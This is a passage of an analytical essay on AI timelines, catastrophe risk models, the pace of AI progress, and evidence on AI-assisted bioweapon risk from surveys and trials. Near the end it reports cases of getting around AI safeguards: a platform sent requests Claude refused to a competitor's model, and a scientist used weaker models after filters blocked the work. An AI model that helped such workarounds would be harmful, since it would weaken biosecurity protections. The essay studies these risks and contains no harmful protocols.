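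Now suppose the forecaster knows the hazard will rise but assumes the rise depends on the calendar year. They calculate the hazard for each year of the ten-year path and use those figures whatever happens to AI. The table compares the three methods for different values of T.

| Time until the threshold | Hazard depends on capability | Hazard fixed by the calendar | Today's hazard held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
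| 5 years | 3.1% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| 15 years | 9.1% | 25.6% | 1.5% |

The calendar method is exact if AI reaches the threshold in ten years, but it understates the hazard if AI takes five years and overstates it if AI takes fifteen. In the five-year case, the calendar hazard is only 0.45% when AI reaches the threshold, while the true hazard is 2%. In the fifteen-year case, the calendar hazard reaches 2% in year ten and almost 9% by the end. But in year ten AI is only two thirds of the way to the threshold, and the true hazard is about 0.7%.

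The two errors do not cancel. If transformative AI is equally likely to take five or fifteen years, the calendar method gives a 13.4% chance that a catastrophe stops it, and the capability method gives 6.1%. The two methods agree when the timeline is ten years, so a forecaster who checked only that central case would miss the difference.

The chance of being stopped depends on how capability grows as well as on when transformative AI arrives. If capability grows with the square of time, AI is a quarter of the way to the threshold after five years and still arrives in year ten. It spends more of the decade at the safer levels, and the chance of being stopped falls from 6.1% to 4.1%. If capability instead follows the square root of time, rising quickly at first and then slowing, the chance is 8.7%. For a given arrival date, the risk is highest when AI reaches the dangerous levels quickly and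 then improves slowly.

The chance of being stopped also depends on how transformative AI is defined. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025), an introduction to models of wear, warns that different failure thresholds on the same paths can give "wildly different" distributions of failure times. If a stricter definition puts the threshold at 1.2 on the capability scale, and capability keeps rising at the same speed, AI needs twelve years to reach it. If the hazard also keeps growing at the same exponential rate, the chance of being stopped rises from 6.1% to 11.1%, although only the definition has changed. The increase comes from disasters in the last two years, which the looser definition would place after the arrival of transformative AI.

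### Which worlds reach the threshold

The same example shows that a disaster hazard changes the forecast for AI even in worlds where no disaster happens. In a set of 1,000 imagined worlds, half would reach the threshold in five years and half in fifteen if no disaster stopped them. About 484 of the 500 fast worlds reach it, compared with about 455 of the 500 slow ones. Fast worlds therefore make up 51.6% of the worlds that reach the threshold, up from 50% at the start. About three quarters of the stopped worlds are slow.

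With these numbers, the effect brings the average arrival date forward by only two months, but it grows with the hazard. If every hazard in the example were ten times as high, 65% of the worlds that reached the threshold would be fast. The effect also depends on the danger being a state risk. If all the danger came from the steps between levels, slow worlds would face no more danger than fast ones.

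Selection of this kind can occur even when the two events are independent. The blog post *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* imagines Alice, who thinks that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years, if nothing gets in the way. She also thinks that a nuclear war would cause extinction at some time in the same period, again with every date equally likely, unless AGI comes first. Without the war, her median date for AGI is 50 years away. But if she considers only the futures in which AGI comes first, the median is about 29 years, because late arrivals are much more likely to lose the race. (The post gives 33 years, which is the mean.)

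The question "When will AGI arrive, assuming no catastrophe happens first?" has two possible answers, and the post argues that most people have in mind the 50-year answer, which imagines a world where catastrophes do not exist. The expert surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by Grace and colleagues used a similar condition, and respondents may have differed in which answer they gave. Neither answer is the probability that AGI actually arrives by a given date, which has to include the worlds where war comes first.

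A reader's comment below the post points out that conditioning a forecast on "no catastrophe" can produce odd results. If a bad event could delay a technology, our estimated date moves later as we imagine the event becoming more severe. Once the event is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, the condition excludes it and the estimate jumps earlier. An AI forecast made this way can therefore include ten-year setbacks and leave out forty-year ones, depending on where the respondent draws the line.

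Another reader objected that if the processes leading to AGI and to nuclear war affect each other, it is unclear what the 50-year answer means. In the valve example, an engineer estimating how long a valve would last with clean oil would also have to account for the wear that dirt causes. Estimating when transformative AI would arrive without the risk of war raises the same problem, because fear of war is one reason governments fund AI.

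### Why data cannot reveal the connection

In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (1975), the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that data on which event came first, and when, cannot by themselves show whether two risks are independent. However closely the risks are connected, a model with two independent risks can always reproduce the same data. A good fit by the independent model is therefore no evidence that the risks are independent.

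Assuming independence can cause a large error even with perfect data. Tsiatis gives an invented example with two connected causes of death. In one version, 61% of individuals would survive to age 5, in arbitrary units, if the first cause were the only one. An analyst with complete records who assumed independence would calculate 17%.

Forecasters of transformative AI have only one history to study, and neither transformative AI nor a stopping catastrophe has happened in it. They also cannot learn much about how the hazard will change from years without a catastrophe. In the worked example, the chance of avoiding a stopping catastrophe through the first five years of the ten-year path is 98.8%, compared with 99.5% if the hazard had stayed at 0.1%. These chances are so close that forecasters cannot tell from five years without a catastrophe whether the hazard is rising.

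*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that, for two common families of models and under certain conditions, Tsiatis's result no longer holds when researchers can measure differences between individuals. In medicine, they can compare thousands of patients who differ in age or treatment. The equivalent here would be to compare many civilisations that had developed AI at different speeds.

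A marker, which measures how far a disease had progressed just before the competing event, can also help. For AI, scores on capability tests could be such a marker. But as Putter and colleagues point out, using a marker still requires an assumption that nobody can test, namely that the two events are independent once the marker is taken into account.

The threshold model assumes that the risks are independent once we know the path of A(t), so learning that a disaster is near should tell us nothing more about when transformative AI would have arrived. That may be false, because rivalry between great powers could lead governments to spend more on AI and also make war more likely at every level of capability. A comment on *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* makes a similar point with ENIAC, an early computer that the US military used for artillery tables and nuclear weapons calculations. A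 forecaster who thinks rivalry matters in this way needs a hazard that depends on both capability and relations between the powers.

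## Whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk

In the worked example, the chance of a stopping catastrophe before transformative AI was 6.1% if AI took ten years to reach the threshold and 3.1% if it took five. Faster progress was safer because the example treated all the danger as state risk, which builds up over time. Under some other assumptions, slower progress is safer. A government trying to avoid a disaster could therefore make one more likely by either slowing AI down or speeding it up.

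### The argument for speed

The fullest version of the argument that speed reduces risk comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Their 2024 draft is about technology as a whole and has three premises:

1. The hazard at any moment depends only on how advanced technology is.
2. Technology keeps advancing and passes through each level once.
3. An acceleration shortens the time the world spends at some levels and changes nothing else.

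The risk from each level of AI capability is the risk per year at that level multiplied by the years spent there. Passing through a range of levels twice as fast therefore halves the risk from that range, even when higher levels are more dangerous. The total risk would fall, although people living through the acceleration would see the risk per year rise sooner and might conclude that faster progress had made them less safe.

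The effect of faster progress on long-run survival depends on how the hazard changes later. If the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough, the cumulative hazard over all time is finite, and an acceleration reduces it. Otherwise a catastrophe will eventually happen, and a temporary acceleration can only change the date. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make survival possible by making an infinite cumulative hazard finite. Permanent stagnation makes a catastrophe certain, because the hazard stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and repeating this enough times would presumably end in disaster.

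The three premises don't imply that the hazard will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and their lives are worth more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, had already found that risk could rise and then fall in this way. The later paper calls the pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists use for pollution. In its simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard today is about 0.1% a year and the probability of surviving indefinitely from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that probability by 0.7 percentage points.

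In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They argue that stagnation is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists, contrary to what earlier work had assumed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, quotes a passage in which they accept that the best growth rate can be finite if fast experimentation is dangerous enough, but say it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. The blog concludes that slowing down is almost never safer, but this does not follow, because the growth rate that minimises risk could be positive and still be lower than the current one.

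### A clock that stops at the threshold

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up risk over the whole future, but for a catastrophe that stops transformative AI from being built, the sum ends when transformative AI arrives. AI progress has only a limited range of levels to cross before then, so the cumulative hazard is finite at any steady speed. Faster progress therefore reduces pure state risk even if the hazard never falls. In the worked example, the hazard rises twentyfold before the threshold, and halving the time taken to reach it still roughly halves the chance of being stopped.

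The part of the argument that relies on wealth is less useful here. In the simulation, the hazard does not begin to fall until about 25 years from now, when growth of 2% a year has made the world about 65% richer. Weaker AI might produce that much growth sooner, but an economy growing that quickly because of AI would be close to meeting the impact definition of transformative AI. Before that threshold, it seems safer to assume that the hazard is still rising.

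The third premise is also hard to satisfy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Faster AI progress is not balanced, because a better model reaches its users within days of release, while hospitals, power grids and treaties change more slowly.

Some kinds of faster progress do not bring transformative AI any sooner. If a company releases a powerful model a year early and transformative AI still arrives on the same date, the world spends an extra year at a more dangerous level. In the worked example, if an early release halfway to the threshold raises capability from 0.5 to 0.7 for one year and leaves the rest of the path unchanged, the hazard for that year rises from about 0.45% to 0.81%, and no later reduction in risk offsets the increase.

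### When the danger comes from each advance

The argument for speed is weakest against step risk. If AI is dangerous only when a developer trains or releases a stronger model whose abilities nobody yet understands, going faster does not change the risk, because reaching the threshold takes the same series of advances at any speed. Bostrom has compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, some of which may be destructive, and drawing the same balls sooner does not change how many are destructive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this kind of risk transition risk, a name that Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, traces to Toby Ord.

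If all the risk is step risk, slowing down therefore doesn't reduce it, but stopping does, because the later advances never happen. Stopping before transformative AI, however, means giving up the technology to avoid the catastrophe. A society that stopped halfway would also still face whatever state risk existed at that level. In the worked example, where all the risk is state risk, a permanent halt halfway to the threshold leaves a 0.45% annual hazard, or a 36% chance of catastrophe over a century.

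Speed can also make each advance more dangerous. If two new models appear in the same month, testers have less time to examine each one, and governments may have to respond to two surprises at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the hazard per year proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress and ζ (zeta) is a constant. The time spent at each level is proportional to 1/Ȧ, so the risk at each level is proportional to

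Ȧ^ζ × 1/Ȧ = Ȧ^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, the speeds cancel and the total stays the same. If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total, and if ζ is above 1, faster progress raises it.

The table extends the worked example to these cases. Every row has the same hazards when the journey takes ten years, so the rows differ only in how the danger changes with speed. ζ is 2 in the rows with "squared" step risk.

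| Source of the danger | 5 years to the threshold | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state risk | 3.1% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| Half state, half step | 4.6% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| All step risk | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Half state, half squared step | 7.6% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| All squared step risk | 11.9% | 6.1% | 4.1% |

When half the danger is state risk and half is squared step risk, the chance of being stopped is lowest when progress takes exactly ten years. Slower progress leaves the world exposed for too long, and faster progress makes each advance too dangerous. This is a simple example of the finite best speed in the 2025 paper. The best speed depends on the mix of the two risks, which nobody has measured for AI.

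Good policy can make faster progress safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, if society is already giving up some consumption for safety, a brief acceleration prompts it to give up more. With the values in their simulation, ζ would then have to exceed 5 for the acceleration to raise risk. The threshold stays at 1 until society starts giving up consumption for safety. The higher threshold also assumes that policy is optimal and that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but laboratory safety equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

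### Defences that improve with time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. They set the hazard equal to the level of technology times a safety factor of (1 + t)^(−2), which represents policies and tools that improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the safety factor falls too slowly to keep the cumulative hazard finite, and the chance of survival is zero.

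The total risk cannot be infinite if it is counted only until transformative AI is built, but the same effect can still make faster progress more dangerous. Suppose that all the danger in the worked example is state risk, and that the hazard at every level of AI halves every two years because defences improve with time, regardless of AI progress. The chance of being stopped is then 1.0% if reaching transformative AI takes five years and 0.6% if it takes fifteen. If the hazard takes five years to halve, the chances are 1.9% and 2.4%, so faster progress is safer. Slower progress therefore lowers the risk only if defences improve quickly and would do so without help from AI.

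The usual reply to worries about misuse is that AI may also provide defences. The same progress that helps an attacker design a pathogen helps governments detect it, and a single number for the level of technology has to represent both effects. The hazard might then peak before the threshold and fall as AI-based defences take over. Suppose it rises from 0.1% a year to 2% by the halfway point and falls back to 0.1% at the threshold. Over ten years the chance of being stopped is 6.1%, the same as when the hazard rose all the way to the threshold, because the hazard spends the same total time at each level. A hazard that falls before the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a lower total risk, since it may peak higher or earlier.

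The best policy would speed up the defences without speeding up the dangers, which economists call differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this may well do more to reduce risk than any change in the overall pace of progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of it could be quite valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon. Slowing all AI progress would also delay its defensive uses.

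### Models of pacing AI development

In 2026 several economists modelled how fast to develop AI in particular. The catastrophe in their models is a loss of human control over AI, but the models still show how state risk, step risk and defence interact.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) divides the hazard equally between state and step risk, as in the second row of the table. At full speed, development takes the 18 months described earlier and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. Gan puts the probability of catastrophe at that speed at 75%, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later model.

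Whether slowing down helps depends on how productive safety research is. If it produces nothing, cutting capability research from 50% of a company's computing power to 7.7% lengthens the 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the extra year only adds state risk. If an ordinary month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a year's pause at the start cuts the probability from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the 8.3% to reproduce the 40%, which is another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the fall illustrates that judgement rather than testing it.

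The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. The first models in Gan's scenario are much less dangerous than the last, so waiting early adds little risk, and the knowledge gained reduces the risk from every later model. With safety research at its usual level, another month of delay stops being worthwhile after about month 16, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the scenario remains to benefit from what is learned.

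An early pause can reduce the risk even if safety research is useless. Gan assumes that companies keep installing chips during the pause, so when development resumes they cross the later, more dangerous levels faster than they would have without a pause. Under this assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while one that starts after about month 13 raises it. Gan notes that this result depends on step risk being proportional to speed. If step risk rose more than proportionally, the faster progress after the pause could make the pause harmful.

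In the worked example, too, a pause adds more risk the later it comes. A ten-year pause today, with no improvement in defences, raises the chance that a catastrophe stops transformative AI from being built from 6.1% to about 7%. The same pause would raise it to about 10% if it came halfway to the threshold, and to about 23% if it came just before. These figures apply if people keep using the models they already have. A pause that also withdrew the most dangerous models would add less risk.

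Competition can push companies to move faster than they would if they chose a speed together. In Gan's racing model, three companies take 18 months, but a common rule that maximised their joint profit would have them take 69, with a 6% probability of catastrophe. If safety research produces no knowledge, the companies would not slow down, whether racing or following the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but raises the probability of doom on one side of a cut-off and lowers it on the other.

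Two differences limit how far these models apply to catastrophes that would stop transformative AI from being built. First, Gan assumes that the danger ends when AI outperforms the experts, perhaps because an AI that is still under control could help make its successors safe. That assumption is hopeful for loss of control, but it holds by definition for catastrophes that prevent transformative AI. Second, the research in Gan's model makes AI systems themselves safer. A year of it might do nothing to protect a city from an engineered disease unless governments also used that year to prepare.

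### What waiting costs

Delaying AI also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. Without the operation, the danger to the patient grows every day. He thinks an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals fit human interests, could counter new bioweapons and help countries avoid war. Without one, the world faces some continuing existential risk, which seems likely to increase as other powerful technologies emerge.

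Any protection transformative AI provides would come only after it is built, so it cannot reduce the risk before then. It does give people a reason to build it sooner, because each year of delay is another year in which a pandemic or war could come first. If weaker AI is making those disasters more likely, the usual version of this argument underestimates the danger of delay, because it treats the background risk as independent of AI.

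In Binder's model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background hazard takes away. If that chance is 80% and the background hazard is 0.5% a year, a year's delay has to raise the chance to more than about 80.4%. If weaker AI has pushed the background hazard up to 2%, the delay has to raise the chance of a safe launch to more than about 81.6%.

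Bostrom leans towards speed for a different reason. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and their main danger is ordinary death. Someone with 40 years left has a risk of dying of roughly 2.5% a year, far more than most estimates of the risk from catastrophe, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could extend that person's life to about 1,400 years. On those numbers, launching at once is better than never launching unless the chance that AI kills everyone is above 97%. When waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay in his model is usually less than ten years. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would leave ordinary deaths out of the risk, and could accept a much longer delay. Bostrom notes that he reached a similar conclusion in 2003.

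Reaching transformative AI sooner also doesn't guarantee that it will be safe. Suppose the danger before the threshold is all state risk, and that transformative AI itself ends in catastrophe 20% of the time if it arrives in five years, but 10% of the time if it arrives in fifteen, because researchers have had longer to prepare. The chance of reaching the threshold is 97% on the fast route and 91% on the slow one, but the chance of reaching it and then avoiding catastrophe is 78% on the fast route and 82% on the slow one. The 2022 essay *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* is about this combined chance, so an argument for delay on its terms can be sound even if delay makes it more likely that a catastrophe will stop transformative AI from being built.

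Bostrom's preferred strategy for many cases is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. If the hazard from weaker AI rises all the way to the threshold, the pause comes when the hazard is highest. In the worked example, a one-year pause there adds about twenty times as much cumulative hazard as a one-year pause today. If AI-based defences have brought the hazard back down by then, the late pause adds no more hazard than the early one. The added hazard also depends on who has access to the new system. A model kept inside a secure laboratory adds little to what an outside attacker can do, so the main danger of misuse during the pause would come from models the public already had.

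## Engineered pandemics made easier by AI

The worked example uses invented hazard rates, but researchers have collected some real evidence on engineered pandemics. They have asked experts how much AI would raise the yearly risk, and they have watched people with no laboratory training attempt biology tasks with and without AI. The two kinds of evidence give different impressions of how much AI matters, and nearly all of it concerns disasters much too small to stop transformative AI from being built.

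### How AI could raise the hazard

The yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic is roughly the number of serious attempts in a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. AI could increase the number of attempts by making the work possible for people with little training, and could make each attempt more likely to succeed by catching mistakes that would otherwise end a project. It could also help trained scientists make a disease worse than any found in nature, which could make a pandemic far more deadly even if pandemics didn't become more frequent.

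The need for laboratory skill has long made it hard to engineer a pandemic. Biologists learn many things through practice that written instructions leave out, such as what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean, which they call tacit knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and members with science degrees, but it tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s.

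*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that AI does give uplift, but mainly on digital tasks. That limit matters if carrying out a plan is harder than making one. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and a 2% chance of carrying it out, for a 1% chance of success overall. An AI that made every plan sound would raise this only to 2%, while one that didn't improve the plans but raised the chance of carrying them out to 20% would raise it to 10%.

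Chan and colleagues describe an analysis which argues that people overstate tacit knowledge as a barrier, and which found that current models can accurately guide a user through reconstructing a live virus. Even if the guidance is accurate, only a laboratory trial can test whether novices can follow it successfully.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

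The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam about fixing failed experiments. Some of the other abilities had effects of similar size, and the generalists gave similar answers.

These two numbers are rough estimates of the hazard at two levels of AI capability. If we treat 0.3% as the risk without the new ability and 1.5% as the risk with it, the probability that an epidemic would not have happened without that ability (PN) is (1.5 − 0.3)/1.5, or 80%. The true figure may be a little higher, because the 0.3% already includes some chance that AI would become that capable by 2028.

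Most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the virologists. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers now implied a risk of 1.5%.

The institute surveyed a second panel after that result, and its estimate was much lower. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the panel's 77 members gave a median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and it covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The panels had different members, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that the first panel had treated the virology exam as a sign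 of much broader ability, and that passing it was less alarming than they had expected.

The second panel's forecasters also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. The middle half of their estimates of the chance of an outbreak ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, directly tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial of 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for four hours each weekday for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and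 OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off.

The trial gave participants goals but no instructions. It trained them only in safety and basic use of AI, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus. The virus was a harmless stand-in that cannot replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that biologists generally consider it simpler to build than influenza.

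In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three tasks. In the internet group, 5 of 76 (6.6%) did.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The other results lean towards a small benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the trial's five tasks (three core and two additional). In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached that step.

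When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help, and fairly good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chances. Small gains could add up over a long project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five independent steps, the whole project would be more than five times as likely to succeed. In the trial, though, the estimated gain for the three core tasks together, using the same statistical model, was only about 1.3 times.

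Records of participants' behavior help explain the small effect. Models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and chemicals to use. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for it to examine. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed in the cell task. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

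It is unclear whether the trial makes a real attempt look easier or harder than it would be. Participants' work was easier because they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain anything, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, could not ask anyone for advice, and were paid by the hour, whereas a determined person could spend a year on the problem and use newer models.

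### What the trial did to the forecasts

Before the results came out, the second panel's median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The panel overestimated both success rates and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear. The 30 superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between. Perhaps people who have done this work for years underestimate how hard it is to learn. Parry and colleagues caution that these groups of forecasters were small.

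Three months later, the institute told panel members the trial's results and asked again about the risk of an outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but this may be partly because panel members had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

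Parry and colleagues also asked which results from a future trial would change the panel's minds. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the panel's median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%, and if half succeeded with AI it would be 1.3%. Making novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory would therefore only about double the estimated risk of an outbreak. This makes sense if most of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory tasks, or if few people want to cause a pandemic.

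The first panel's answers support the same conclusion. When the institute asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, they put the yearly risk at only 1.25%. They must have thought that very few of those non-experts would try, or that most attempts would not kill 100,000 people.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would beat virologists in an exam and overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. After seeing the results, the panel expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These new forecasts deserve little weight because the earlier ones missed by so much.

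### Why novices do better at a computer

AI's effect is much larger for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. ("Dual-use" research can serve good or harmful ends, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. Expert results without AI were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

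The study was small, with ten people from fields such as English and philosophy doing the written questions and 47 people with technical backgrounds doing the coding tasks, usually one each. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. But the effect was large, and the study may understate what AI can do, because the models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help, so a novice who simply trusted the AI would often have done better.

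The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 10% of people succeeded without AI, about 34% would succeed with it.

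These findings are compatible with the Active Site trial. Novices with AI are much better at answering questions and writing plans, and perhaps slightly better at laboratory work. However, the UK institute reports that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no such link. The UK institute gives no figures for these studies, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them.

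The gap between how much AI helps with digital tasks and how much it helps with lab work may also narrow. Chan and colleagues describe tests in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by a model. If machines do more of the lab work, novices will need less hands-on skill, and the large gains on digital tasks will matter more.

### Novices or experts

Trials of novices may be a poor test of the risk, because people with training can benefit from a new model long before novices can. Trained people can ask precise questions, notice when an AI is wrong and do the physical work. A trial in which novices succeed could therefore come too late to serve as a warning. Past cases also involved trained people. Aum Shinrikyo's programme relied on members with scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax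 letters that killed five people in 2001.

Chan and colleagues distinguish four types of user. People acting alone mainly gain information and remain limited by their skills. Organised groups can pool skills and act on the information. Laboratory insiders already have access that gets them past many of the checks. Governments gain the least relative to what they can already do, but even a modest improvement to a large programme could matter more than a big improvement to an amateur's chances.

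The main argument for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 untrained people try to start a pandemic in a typical year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and that two trained scientists also try, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The total risk is about 0.3% a year, of which the scientists contribute 0.2%. If AI multiplies the novices' chance by 1.4, as in the trial, the total becomes 0.34%. If it doubles the scientists' chance instead, the total becomes 0.5%. But if it makes novices 20 times as likely to succeed, they alone contribute 2%.

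AI uplift to experts probably matters more today than uplift to novices, though that could reverse if AI ever removes the laboratory barrier. For a catastrophe that stops AI development, there is another reason to focus on experts. A novice is most likely to copy a known disease, and people may already have some immunity or a vaccine. Making something much worse takes research, so AI would have to help somebody who can do that research.

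There is far less evidence about experts. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study from the GPT-4 era in which 100 participants planned a biological threat with or without AI. AI gave at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people behind the Active Site trial says that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run. Researchers would have to recruit the teams, decide what counts as success on a new problem, and avoid doing dangerous research themselves. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. The post recommends a new trial every six months.

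### The evidence in late 2026

The models tested in the trial are now more than a year old, but Chan and colleagues still treated the trial as the main evidence on AI and hands-on virology in September 2026. More recent evidence comes mostly from how people use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which researchers used Claude models for biology that could support weapons development.

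Two of the five cases involved viruses that researchers wanted to make more transmissible or better adapted to mammals. In the first, a platform that served dozens of scientists disguised where its users were and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. In the second, a scientist planned experiments on bird flu over several weeks. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the scientist used weak ones, which the company judged to provide mostly clerical help. In the third case, a user had Claude draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application about how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The last two cases concerned toxins, which cannot spread from person to person.

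Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines. It describes the cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of serious dual-use research linked to governments that worry it. The cases support the view that trained people are the ones to watch, since the users were working scientists, several with government funding. However, Anthropic chose which cases to publish and can see only its own platform, so the cases don't show how common such work is.

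Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It says it can no longer give this assurance for its current models, though they may still be below that level.

Bettelheim and Owens (2026) write in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that a Stanford team reported an AI-designed synthetic virus in August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe similar work in which models wrote complete genomes and 16 of the resulting viruses functioned, though these infect bacteria, not people. They add that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory, and that a dangerous one would need several further traits, such as spreading easily and causing severe illness.

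Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The experts thought the main danger was that less skilled people and states would become able to develop one. The Active Site trial did not find this kind of uplift with 2025 models.

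### Biological defences

The first panel thought that safeguards could remove most of the risk that AI added. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, two measures together cut the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. Companies would have to keep their best models private and stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous answers. Major economies would have to require firms that make DNA to check their customers and orders.

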